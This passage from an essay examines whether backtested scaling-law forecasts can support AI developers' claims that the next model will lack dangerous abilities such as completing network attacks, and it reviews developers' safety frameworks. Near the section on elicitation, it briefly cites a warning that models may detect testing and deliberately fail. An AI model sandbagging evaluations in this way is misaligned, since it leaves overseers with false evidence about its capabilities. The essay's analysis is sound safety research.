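The researchers are more cautious about longer leads. When they fitted separate curves to independent samples of 128 runs at each of four sizes, the curves agreed near the data but diverged farther from it, because the samples gave different estimates of the loss that no amount of scale can remove. The researchers also predict only loss. They assume that models with the same training data and loss have the same abilities, but acknowledge that those abilities may be hard to predict. A developer therefore can't tell from an accurate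 loss forecast when a model will first complete a network attack.

### Average accuracy and single tasks

Gadre, Smyrnis and colleagues (2024), in *Language models scale reliably with over-training and on downstream tasks*, predicted loss from compute and then accuracy from loss. They trained 104 models on three text datasets, fitted curves to models with up to 1.4 billion parameters, and predicted the results of a model with 6.9 billion. The table gives the relative error in the predicted share of wrong answers.

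| Training text | Average of 17 tasks | ARC-Easy | LAMBADA | OpenBookQA | HellaSwag |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| C4 | 0.14% | 29% | 15% | 17% | 80% |
| RedPajama | 0.05% | 5% | 14% | 8% | 26% |
| RefinedWeb | 2.94% | 26% | 17% | 2% | 82% |

An 80% error is very large. If the model actually got 30% of the HellaSwag questions wrong, the forecast would have been either 54% or 6%.

Averages are easier to predict because errors on different tasks partly cancel. If the errors on 17 tasks were independent and of similar size, averaging would shrink them by a factor of √17, or about four. The four single-task errors for RedPajama average 13%, so an error of around 3% in the average would not have been surprising, and 0.05% was probably partly luck. The result also depended heavily on the 1.4-billion-parameter model. When Gadre and colleagues removed it from the second fit, the error rose from 0.05%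 to 10.64%. Without it, the predicted model used about 280 times as much compute as the largest model in the fit, up from about 24 times.

None of these results test forecasts for tasks on which models still score near chance. Gadre and colleagues started with 46 tasks and kept the 17 on which at least one model with 154 million parameters scored 10 or more points above chance. Snell and colleagues cite Gadre and colleagues' paper and Owen (2024) as evidence that forecasters can predict scores very accurately once models score above chance. Gadre and colleagues' figures support that for averages across tasks but not for single tasks, and a developer worried about one dangerous ability needs a forecast for a single task.

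Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025), in *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, re-examined all 46 tasks. On 18 of them (39%), performance followed a straight line after a simple transformation of the loss. On the other 28, it got worse with scale, rose and then fell, was very noisy, showed no trend, or jumped. The researchers judged how well the line fitted existing results and held out no models, so 39% is not a backtest pass rate. The backtest pass rate could be higher, since some of the jumps follow a sigmoid, or lower, since a good fit can extrapolate badly.

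They also compared their results on ten of these tasks with those of another group, which used different models and prompts. Three tasks showed clearly different trends. Accuracy on CommonsenseQA went up and down with scale in one set of results and rose steadily in the other, though the first group's version of the test had fewer answer options. BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, seemed to show no trend in the second set only because the models covered too narrow a range of loss. A forecaster with only those models could easily have mistaken the start of a rise for flat performance.

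Even the text used to measure loss can change the conclusion. On CoQA, a conversational question-answering test, models trained on RedPajama seemed to improve sooner than models trained on C4 when the researchers measured loss on C4. When they measured it on computer code, the order reversed. A method that passes with one prompt format and one loss measurement therefore needs retesting before anyone relies on it with others.

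### Why multiple-choice accuracy is hard to forecast

*Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?* (Schaeffer, Schoelkopf and colleagues, 2024) traces where predictability is lost between loss and accuracy. It measures how closely the score on each question followed training compute across five model families and twelve multiple-choice benchmarks.

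The first measure was the logarithm of the probability that a model gives to the correct answer, out of everything it could write. Its correlation with compute was above 0.75 for about 90% of the questions in ARC-Challenge, a school science test. Rescaling the probabilities so that the listed options added up to 100% reduced that share to about 40%, and marking each answer right or wrong reduced it further. Using the Brier score instead of right-or-wrong marking didn't restore the lost correlation.

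The wrong options make accuracy hard to forecast. Suppose a small model gives the correct option a probability of 10% and the most tempting wrong option 8%. A larger model gives them 20% and 25%. The probability of the correct option has doubled, as a smooth trend might predict, but the larger model answers incorrectly. A researcher therefore also has to forecast how the probability of each wrong option will change.

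This explanation covers only multiple-choice tests. A network attack has no list of wrong options, and it is hard because a model must get a long series of steps right.

### A new test from the floor

van Adrichem, Bailey and colleagues (2026), in *Hinted Scaling Laws*, start with models that score close to zero and make the benchmark easier by giving hints. They can show the model the first part of a worked solution (truncation), show the whole solution with some words hidden (masking), or let a stronger model influence each token that the weak model writes (logit mixing). The hint level *H* is zero for the original benchmark and rises as the hints get stronger. They fit one curve to the scores at all hint levels:

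score = max(*F*, *B* + (*A* − *B*) · σ(*β*₁*C* + *β*₂*H* + *β*₃)),

where *C* is the logarithm of compute or model size, *F* is the floor, and *A* and *B* are the sigmoid's upper and lower limits. The curve treats a stronger hint like a larger model. Weak models with hints show how fast scores rise, and setting *H* to zero gives the forecast for a larger model without hints. Finetuning plays the same role in Snell and colleagues' method.

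The best result comes from Delphi, a series of models built for research on scaling. Without hints, the models trained with less than 10²² FLOP got only 0.5% to 2% of GSM8K right, no better than always giving the most common answer. Using logit mixing on models trained with up to 10²⁰ FLOP, the researchers predicted the score of a model trained with 10²³ FLOP to within 3 points of the actual 25.9%. That model used a thousand times more compute than the largest model in the fit, compared with four times more in the finetuning test. An ordinary curve fitted to the same models gave a prediction 13 points too low.

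A broader test applied the average of the truncation and masking forecasts to five pairs of a model family and a benchmark. The benchmarks included AIME, an American mathematics competition, and Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard expert questions. The average forecast beat an ordinary sigmoid in 17 of 19 comparisons. Across all families and benchmarks, the median error was 4.3 points for hinted forecasts and 21 points for the ordinary sigmoid.

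The sigmoid was a weak baseline because near-zero scores barely constrain it. In one comparison, it predicted almost 100% for a model that scored 12%, an error of 88 points, while the hinted forecast was off by 3. A forecast of zero would have been off by only 12, so most of the hinted forecast's 85-point advantage came from the choice of baseline. On Delphi, a forecast of zero would have been off by 26 points, and the hinted forecast was much better than both that and the sigmoid.

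There are other reasons for caution. On Delphi, when the lead in compute was more than tenfold, masking alone forecast scores much too low and truncation alone forecast scores much too high, so their average did well partly because the errors cancelled. The main results also leave out every pair in which all the models scored zero, which appear only in an appendix, because the researchers considered prediction trivial there. These are the pairs that would show whether the method predicts successes that don't happen. The method also needs a correct worked solution to every problem, which nobody has for unsolved problems like those in FrontierMath Erdős.

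Still, the test covers harder questions than most earlier tests. *Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics* (2026) noted that nobody had tested earlier scaling laws for accuracy on demanding reasoning tasks such as graduate-level science and olympiad programming.

### The tests side by side

The table covers the main tests described so far, with loss first, then scores above the floor, then scores at or near the floor. It leaves out human forecasts and trends that nobody published as predictions.

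| Test | Fitted models | Held-out models | Fit began at the floor? | Lead | Criterion | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Choshen and colleagues | Smaller models in each family | Largest models | Loss only | Varies | Relative error | About 4% at best, baseline 18% |
| *Small-Scale Experiments* | 4M–34M parameters | 268M | Loss only | About 60× compute | Error in loss | Accurate after heavy tuning |
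| Lourie and colleagues | All | None | Mixed | None | Good fit | 18 of 46 tasks |
| Gadre and colleagues | Up to 1.4B | 6.9B | No | About 24× compute | Relative error | Average 0.05–2.9%, single tasks 2–82% |
| *Neural Neural Scaling Laws* | Earlier checkpoints | Later checkpoints | No | Varies | Error against logistic curve | 1.99% against 3.56% |
| OpenAI, GPT-4 | Much smaller models | GPT-4 | No | At least 1,000× compute | Closeness to actual pass rate | Accurate except on easiest problems |
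| Schaeffer, Levi and colleagues | Pythia checkpoints | Pythia 12B | No | Up to 100× compute | Error in log pass rate | About 10% on GSM8K |
| Ruan and colleagues | 47 weaker models | 30 stronger, then 20 newer | No | Up to about 450× compute | Error against compute curve | Under half on all four main tasks |
| Pimpale and colleagues | Models up to early 2025 | Best models of late 2025 | No | 11 months | Distance from best result | 6 points too high, 16 too low |
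| Zhang and colleagues | One period | Next period | No | One period, none in compute | Coverage within 2 points | 4 of 6 benchmarks |
| Bowyer and colleagues | Weaker half | Top 30% | No | Gap in scores | Error against random sample | Regression three times worse |
| *Evaluating Model Capabilities After Benchmark Saturation* | One half-year | Next half-year | No, at the ceiling | Half a year | Error against average ability | Better in 6 of 10 tests |
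| Hu and colleagues | 0.03B–1.5B | 2.4B | Partly | 2.5× compute | Relative error | 0.05–19% on four forecasts |
| Snell and colleagues | 3B checkpoints | 7B and 13B | Yes | 1.9–4.3× compute | Within 0.1 nats | 4 of 4 benchmarks |
| van Adrichem and colleagues, truncation and masking | Smaller models in five families | Largest models | In some fits | Varies | Error against sigmoid | Better in 17 of 19 |
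| van Adrichem and colleagues, logit mixing | Up to 10²⁰ FLOP | 10²³ FLOP | Yes | 1,000× compute | Error in points | Within 3 points |
| Howe | 15 small models | 35 small models | Yes | About 975 steps | Inside 90% range | 34 of 35 |

Only the last few rows of the table are about models that still fail, and Howe forecasts when a known change will happen within one training run, not what a larger model will be able to do. There appears to be no systematic survey of backtests that start from models that still fail. The tests in the table are too few, and their criteria too different, to support an overall pass rate.

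### What a few passes can show

The calculation for consecutive failures also applies to consecutive passes. A method that fails on 53% of tasks would pass four independent tests in a row about 5% of the time. Four passes out of four therefore do not rule out, at 95% confidence, a method that fails more often than it succeeds.

A method needs 29 passes without a failure to bring the upper limit on its failure rate below 10%, and 59 to bring it below 5%. With one failure, it needs 46 tests to get below 10%. No method in the table has a long enough record from the floor to meet the 10% limit. Howe's comes closest, with one failure in 35 tests on small models, which gives an upper limit of about 13%.

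These figures assume that the tests are independent, but tests on the same series of models share checkpoints, loss measurements and held-out models, so one odd model can affect many results at once.

van Adrichem and colleagues' results show how strong this effect can be. They made nine forecasts for the largest Delphi model with logit mixing, each from a different number of smaller models. With several random seeds at most compute levels, the mean error was 3.3 points. With only the original seed at each level, it was 10.2. Their 19 comparisons with the sigmoid likewise involve only five pairs of a family and a benchmark, and within each pair the target is always the same largest model. The score of that target may itself depend on its random seed, as *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns* found for small models.

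A standard formula gives a rough idea of the cost. If the results of any two tests have correlation *ρ*, then *n* tests carry about as much information as

*n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)*ρ*)

independent ones. With *ρ* = 0.2, 29 tasks on one series count as about 4.4 independent tests, hardly more than the four with which this calculation began. Adding tasks could never bring the total above five. Nobody has measured *ρ* for these backtests, but the formula shows why a second model series is usually worth more than another dozen benchmarks. Snell and colleagues' repeat of the MMLU forecast on OpenLLaMA V2 is valuable for this reason, though it covers only one benchmark.

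### Failures that nobody publishes

A count of published passes is also too high if researchers are more likely to publish a success. Let *p* be the true pass rate, *s* the chance that a researcher publishes a pass, and *u* the chance that they publish a failure. The pass rate in the literature is then

*ps* / (*ps* + (1 − *p*)*u*).

If half of all tests pass, and researchers publish 80% of the passes but only 20% of the failures, the published pass rate is 80%. More publications would not correct this. Even 29 published passes without a failure would mean little if ten failed tests had gone unpublished, because the real failure rate would be 10 out of 39, or 26%.

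Nobody knows how many failed backtests exist. Researchers have an understandable reason not to publish them, because a failure may only show that they tuned something badly. *Small-Scale Experiments* makes this argument about scaling laws from small models. Some failures do appear in papers about successes. Van Adrichem and colleagues report that logit mixing forecast poorly for the other model families they tried, where the helper had to come from the same family.

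Howe's preprint describes in unusual detail what failed. In a first round of tests on small networks, one early-warning signal gave a median warning of 34,200 training steps. Howe then preregistered a second round, in which the signal raised false alarms and turned out to respond mainly to changes Howe had made to the training. If Howe had published after the first round, the signal would have appeared in the literature as a pass.

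## From a passed backtest to the claim that a model will fail

Suppose a method has passed its backtest and now forecasts that the next model will fail at a dangerous task. A developer who uses this forecast in a safety argument relies on five premises:

1. The researchers fixed the method before they scored it.
2. The method passed on tasks that resemble the dangerous one in the ways that matter.
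3. The next model stands to the models in the new fit as the held-out models stood to theirs.
4. Elicitation in the backtest was comparable to what users will try on the next model.
5. The method now forecasts no success.

Even if every premise is true, the conclusion that the next model will fail is only probable. How probable it is depends on how often the method's forecasts of failure are wrong. In the earlier example of 100 unsolved tasks, the selective forecaster predicted failure on 80, and the next model solved one of those 80. Its forecasts of failure were wrong 1.25% of the time, compared with 4% for a forecaster who always predicts failure.

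The criterion for passing a backtest also has to match the claim. The CoLA forecast by Snell and colleagues passed although emergence came slightly earlier than predicted. For a model with a loss of 1.80 nats, which is between the predicted and actual points of emergence, the method would have forecast a score at the floor when the model was already above it. A developer who claims that a model will fail should count that error as a failed backtest.

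### Fixing the method in advance

This premise is the easiest to satisfy, because researchers can publish their code with a time stamp before scoring it. But the developer makes another choice later, when several methods with good records disagree about the next model. If three independent methods each miss 10% of first successes, at least one of them has a 27% chance of forecasting failure for a model that will succeed. A developer who is free to pick that method can produce a falsely reassuring forecast nearly three times as often as any single method would. The developer should name the method, or a rule for combining several, before running any of them on the dangerous task.

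### Tasks that no model has solved

Researchers can backtest a forecast of a first success only on a task that some model has solved. The dangerous task is assumed to be unsolved, and once a model solves it, a warning comes too late. Success on a similar task may help only briefly. Mythos Preview's completion of AISI's 32-step network attack let researchers test methods for forecasting success on the second simulation, but AISI reported success on that one too only about a month later.

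Being unsolved doesn't in itself make a dangerous task different from the tasks in a backtest, since every one of those was also unsolved at the cutoff. A forecaster who had only weak models' scores on GSM8K was in much the same position as someone forecasting a dangerous ability now. Other differences could still affect the forecast, such as the number of steps in the task and the supply of worked examples.

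Worked examples for finetuning can be scarce even for ordinary benchmarks. MMLU has no formal training set, so Snell and colleagues finetuned on its test questions and measured performance on a separate validation set. A dangerous task may have only a few known examples, or none that a developer would want to put in a training set. Passing a backtest with hundreds of examples doesn't show that a method works with so few or none.

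Many dangerous abilities are also broader than any one scored task. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), which describes how the company tracks abilities that could cause severe harm, defines a Critical level for cybersecurity. A model can reach that level by finding and exploiting previously unknown flaws in many well-defended real systems without human help. A forecaster would have to predict benchmark scores and then judge which scores would show that a model has that ability. A backtest on benchmarks checks only the prediction of scores.

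Developers can reduce this gap by using a series of increasingly hard tasks from the same field and testing the method each time a model solves one. These tests are better evidence than a record on grammar and school mathematics, but someone still has to judge how close the hardest solved task is to the dangerous one.

### The step to the next model

The finetuning method passed at leads of 1.9 to 4.3 times in training compute. Pimpale and colleagues cite a 2022 estimate that the compute of large training runs doubles about every nine months. At that rate, the leads correspond to about 8 to 19 months of progress, which would often cover the next model.

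A single developer can increase training compute much faster than the trend. Meta trained Llama 3.1 405B with about 45 times the compute of its largest Llama 2 model, released a year earlier. The logit-mixing forecast covered a 1,000-fold increase, but only for one series of models and one benchmark.

The developer knows roughly how much compute it plans to use, so if the planned step is longer than the tested lead, it can divide the step and make a new forecast at each stage. A 45-fold increase takes three steps of about 3.6 times each. This works only if the developer stops to test the intermediate models, and it assumes that compute is the main source of improvement.

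### A change in how models improve

Reasoning models broke that assumption because they improved partly through training that taught them to reason at length and partly by using more computation to answer each question. Pimpale and colleagues' compute figures, for example, leave out training after pretraining and the computation used for answering. A forecast could therefore reach exactly as far ahead in pretraining compute as the backtest did and still span a much larger jump in ability.

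One reply is to add the new source of improvement to the method and backtest it on releases from before and after the change. Researchers should do this, but a method that forecasts well across the arrival of reasoning models has passed only one test of this kind, and the next change may have a different source.

A rare change can account for most of the risk even if the method is excellent in normal times. Suppose that 5% of first successes come with a change in training that the method can't handle. It misses half of those successes and only 1% of the others. Its overall miss rate is

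0.05 × 50% + 0.95 × 1% = 3.45%,

and nearly three-quarters of the misses come from the rare changes. A backtest on 20 independent first successes would have a 36% chance of including none that came with such a change. The researcher would then be measuring the 1% miss rate and would have no sign of the larger risk.

The chance that a forecast of failure is wrong can also rise without the method getting worse, because a model that solves more tasks gives the method more successes to miss. If the next model solved 20 of the 100 tasks instead of four, and the selective forecaster still caught three-quarters of the successes with the same false-alarm rate, 7% of its forecasts of failure would be wrong instead of 1.25%.

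### Better tools and more attempts

A backtest usually measures the fitted and held-out models with similar prompts, tools and budgets. This makes the comparison fair, but the forecast then applies only to those conditions. Users can write better tools or make more attempts, which can produce a first success after earlier scores of zero, even without a new model.

A forecaster can allow for this by counting better elicitation as part of the lead. Suppose new tools improve results as much as tripling the training compute would. If the method has passed at a fourfold lead, the next model's own compute can add only a factor of about 1.3 (4 ÷ 3) before the forecast exceeds the tested lead. The conversion will be rough, since tools may help a lot on one task and hardly at all on another.

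Anthropic tried to set elicitation at the level of a realistic attacker in version 2.2 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025), a voluntary framework for catastrophic risks. It required tests without safety training that might hide an ability, and told testers to consider the tools, finetuning and expert prompting an attacker could use. It also left headroom for improvements in the months after testing, but acknowledged that these were very difficult to estimate. A backtest could help estimate them by scoring the same past models with the tools of their release date and with tools from six months later.

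Some scores of zero may also understate what a model can do. The current version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) warns that AI may increasingly be able to detect and manipulate testing. If a model fails deliberately, its zero distorts the fit, and accurate forecasts for models that tried their best don't show how well the method would work in that case.

### A forecast of no success

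Many methods don't forecast "no success" in the sense that a safety argument requires. In Snell and colleagues' forecast for APPS, the floor included a model that solved about one problem in 600. This is sensible for locating the main rise in scores, but on a dangerous task, a success rate of one in 600 could matter a great deal. A forecast that the next model will stay on this kind of floor therefore doesn't imply that the model will be safe.

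The developer also needs a probability, because a method whose best guess puts emergence beyond the next model may still give a 30% chance that emergence comes sooner. In Snell and colleagues' backtests, the probability was concentrated near the true emergence point but had a moderately long tail. If a missed success is nine times as bad as a false alarm, the developer should prepare once the chance reaches 10%, and 30% is well above that.

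### The case for relying on backtests anyway

Most of these objections apply equally to forecasts that nobody has backtested. A developer who rejects every formal method still has to decide when to test again and when stronger security must be ready, and both decisions depend on an assumption about how fast abilities will improve. An expert's intuition about the next model also comes from past models, and it is harder to fix in advance and score than a published formula.

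Backtests also reveal errors that can't be seen from how well a model fits. The straight lines in Pimpale and colleagues' two-step methods all had an R² above 0.91, so each accounted for more than 91% of the variation among frontier models. Yet in the backtest of the complete methods, the worst had more than twice the error of the best, and the R² of its line would have given a forecaster little reason to avoid it.

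A developer can therefore use backtests to discard bad methods and rank the rest, even if it can't trust the best one completely. The ranking may change with a longer lead or a stronger group of models, as Bowyer and colleagues' regression showed, so the backtest should use the lead that the developer faces.

The opposing view is that choosing a forecasting method by its backtest error improves forecasts of ordinary progress but does not reduce the main danger. If most of the successes that forecasts wrongly rule out come from rare changes in training, choosing the method with the lowest error in normal periods may hardly reduce the total risk. A good backtest record could even increase the risk if a developer tests less often because of it.

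I think the opposing view is right about claims that a model can't do something, where one missed success can invalidate the whole argument. The view is much weaker when the developer uses a forecast only to decide which method to drop or when to run the next test, because a later test can correct a mistake.

### Three uses and the evidence they need

| Use of the backtest | Evidence needed | Available from published tests? |
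|---|---|---|
| Disqualify a method | A clear failure in a fair test | Yes, for several methods |
| Decide when to test again | The size of past errors at a similar lead, especially forecasts that were too late | Partly, mostly for short leads |
| Support a claim that the next model will fail | A very low miss rate on many independent, similar tasks, with realistic elicitation and across changes in training | No |

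Disqualifying a method takes the least evidence. Suppose its designers claim that it misses at most 1% of first successes. If they are right, ten independent tests have less than a 10% chance of producing a miss, so one miss is a reason to doubt the claim and two are strong evidence against it. Before rejecting the method, the researcher should check that the failure didn't come from a faulty task or poor tuning.

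A developer deciding when to test again needs to know how late the forecasts tend to be. On CoLA, the finetuning method's forecast was too late by a factor of about 1.8 in compute. If the same method now predicts a first success at four times the current compute, testing at 2.2 times the current compute would allow for an error of that size. One benchmark is a poor basis for choosing the margin, but testing too early wastes only some time and money.

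The developer should also set a time limit, because tools improve between training runs. It should test every substantially stronger model regardless of the forecast. Claude Opus 4.6, which failed AISI's network attack, was released only two months before AISI reported that Mythos Preview had succeeded. A developer required to retest only every six months would have missed this change.

Claiming that a model will fail takes far more evidence than a passed backtest provides. To show with 95% confidence that a method misses fewer than 1% of first successes, researchers would need 299 independent tests without a miss, and no published method comes close to that. Even such a record would apply only to the kinds of task, elicitation and training that were tested.

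A developer rarely needs to base a release decision on such a forecast, since it can test the finished model first. The forecast matters more before the model exists, when the developer must decide whether to start training and how soon to have its security and safeguards ready. If the forecast can't support a claim that the model will fail, the developer can prepare as though the model might succeed.

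### What developers' frameworks say

METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists 12 developers with published safety policies. Most of the policies define dangerous capability levels to compare with test results. A developer that tests only at intervals also has to allow for progress before the next test.

Anthropic's original policy required a sixfold buffer in scale between tested models and dangerous capabilities. In an October 2024 entry in its log of policy changes, Anthropic (2026) admits that its tests in one area were not explicitly designed to establish this buffer. It couldn't predict the buffer with confidence using its techniques, so it relied on observations and rough predictions. At the time, a month after the first reasoning models came out, Anthropic considered the risk minimal as long as abilities improved fairly smoothly with scale, but noted that it might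 need quantitative predictions later.

Version 2.2 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, which took effect in May 2025, required informal forecasts of how much further training and elicitation would improve results before the next full round of tests. Anthropic said it aimed to improve these forecasts enough to rely on them for judgments about risk. A new round was due after six months of improvements in finetuning and elicitation, or after a fourfold rise in "effective compute", which counts better algorithms as if they were extra training compute. Of the finetuning method's four forecasts, only the one for MMLU had passed at a lead of more than four times, and that lead was measured in raw compute within a single model series.

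The current version, 3.4, took effect in July 2026 and has no such forecasting requirement. Anthropic promises a risk report every three to six months, plus a separate analysis when it publicly deploys a model significantly more capable than those it has already analysed. The policy's changelog still includes the 2024 statement that the science of evaluations was not mature enough to confidently predict the necessary buffer.

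Even judging a finished model can be hard. In February 2026, Anthropic decided that Claude Opus 4.6 could not fully automate the work of an entry-level researcher at the company. But it repeated a warning from the system cards for Opus 4.5 and 4.6, the safety documents published with those models, that confidently ruling this out was getting harder and required more subjective judgement than it would like.

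Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) uses alert thresholds meant to warn that a model may reach a critical level before the next assessment. Google says it may test more often or adjust the thresholds if progress becomes too fast for its safety buffer. A safety framework on METR's website includes a more explicit forecast, committing the developer to fit scaling laws that predict how much training compute its models would need to exceed its thresholds.

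Neither Anthropic's current policy nor Google's description of its assessment process reports a backtest. The closest published example from a developer is OpenAI's forecast of GPT-4's programming scores, which covered problems that much smaller models could already solve.

Developers could backtest their own buffers with records they already have. For each past model they judged safely below a critical level, they could check whether the next model reached that level before the next scheduled assessment. OpenAI's recent models would make a useful case. OpenAI had rated earlier models, including GPT-5.6 Sol, High in cybersecurity, one level below Critical. In August 2026 it said it could not rule out Critical for its upcoming model, Astra. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) cites this preliminary evidence about Astra as one reason for strengthening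 safeguards throughout training, and Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reports that the company was rewriting the Preparedness Framework. On 1 September, OpenAI named Astra its first model at the Critical level.
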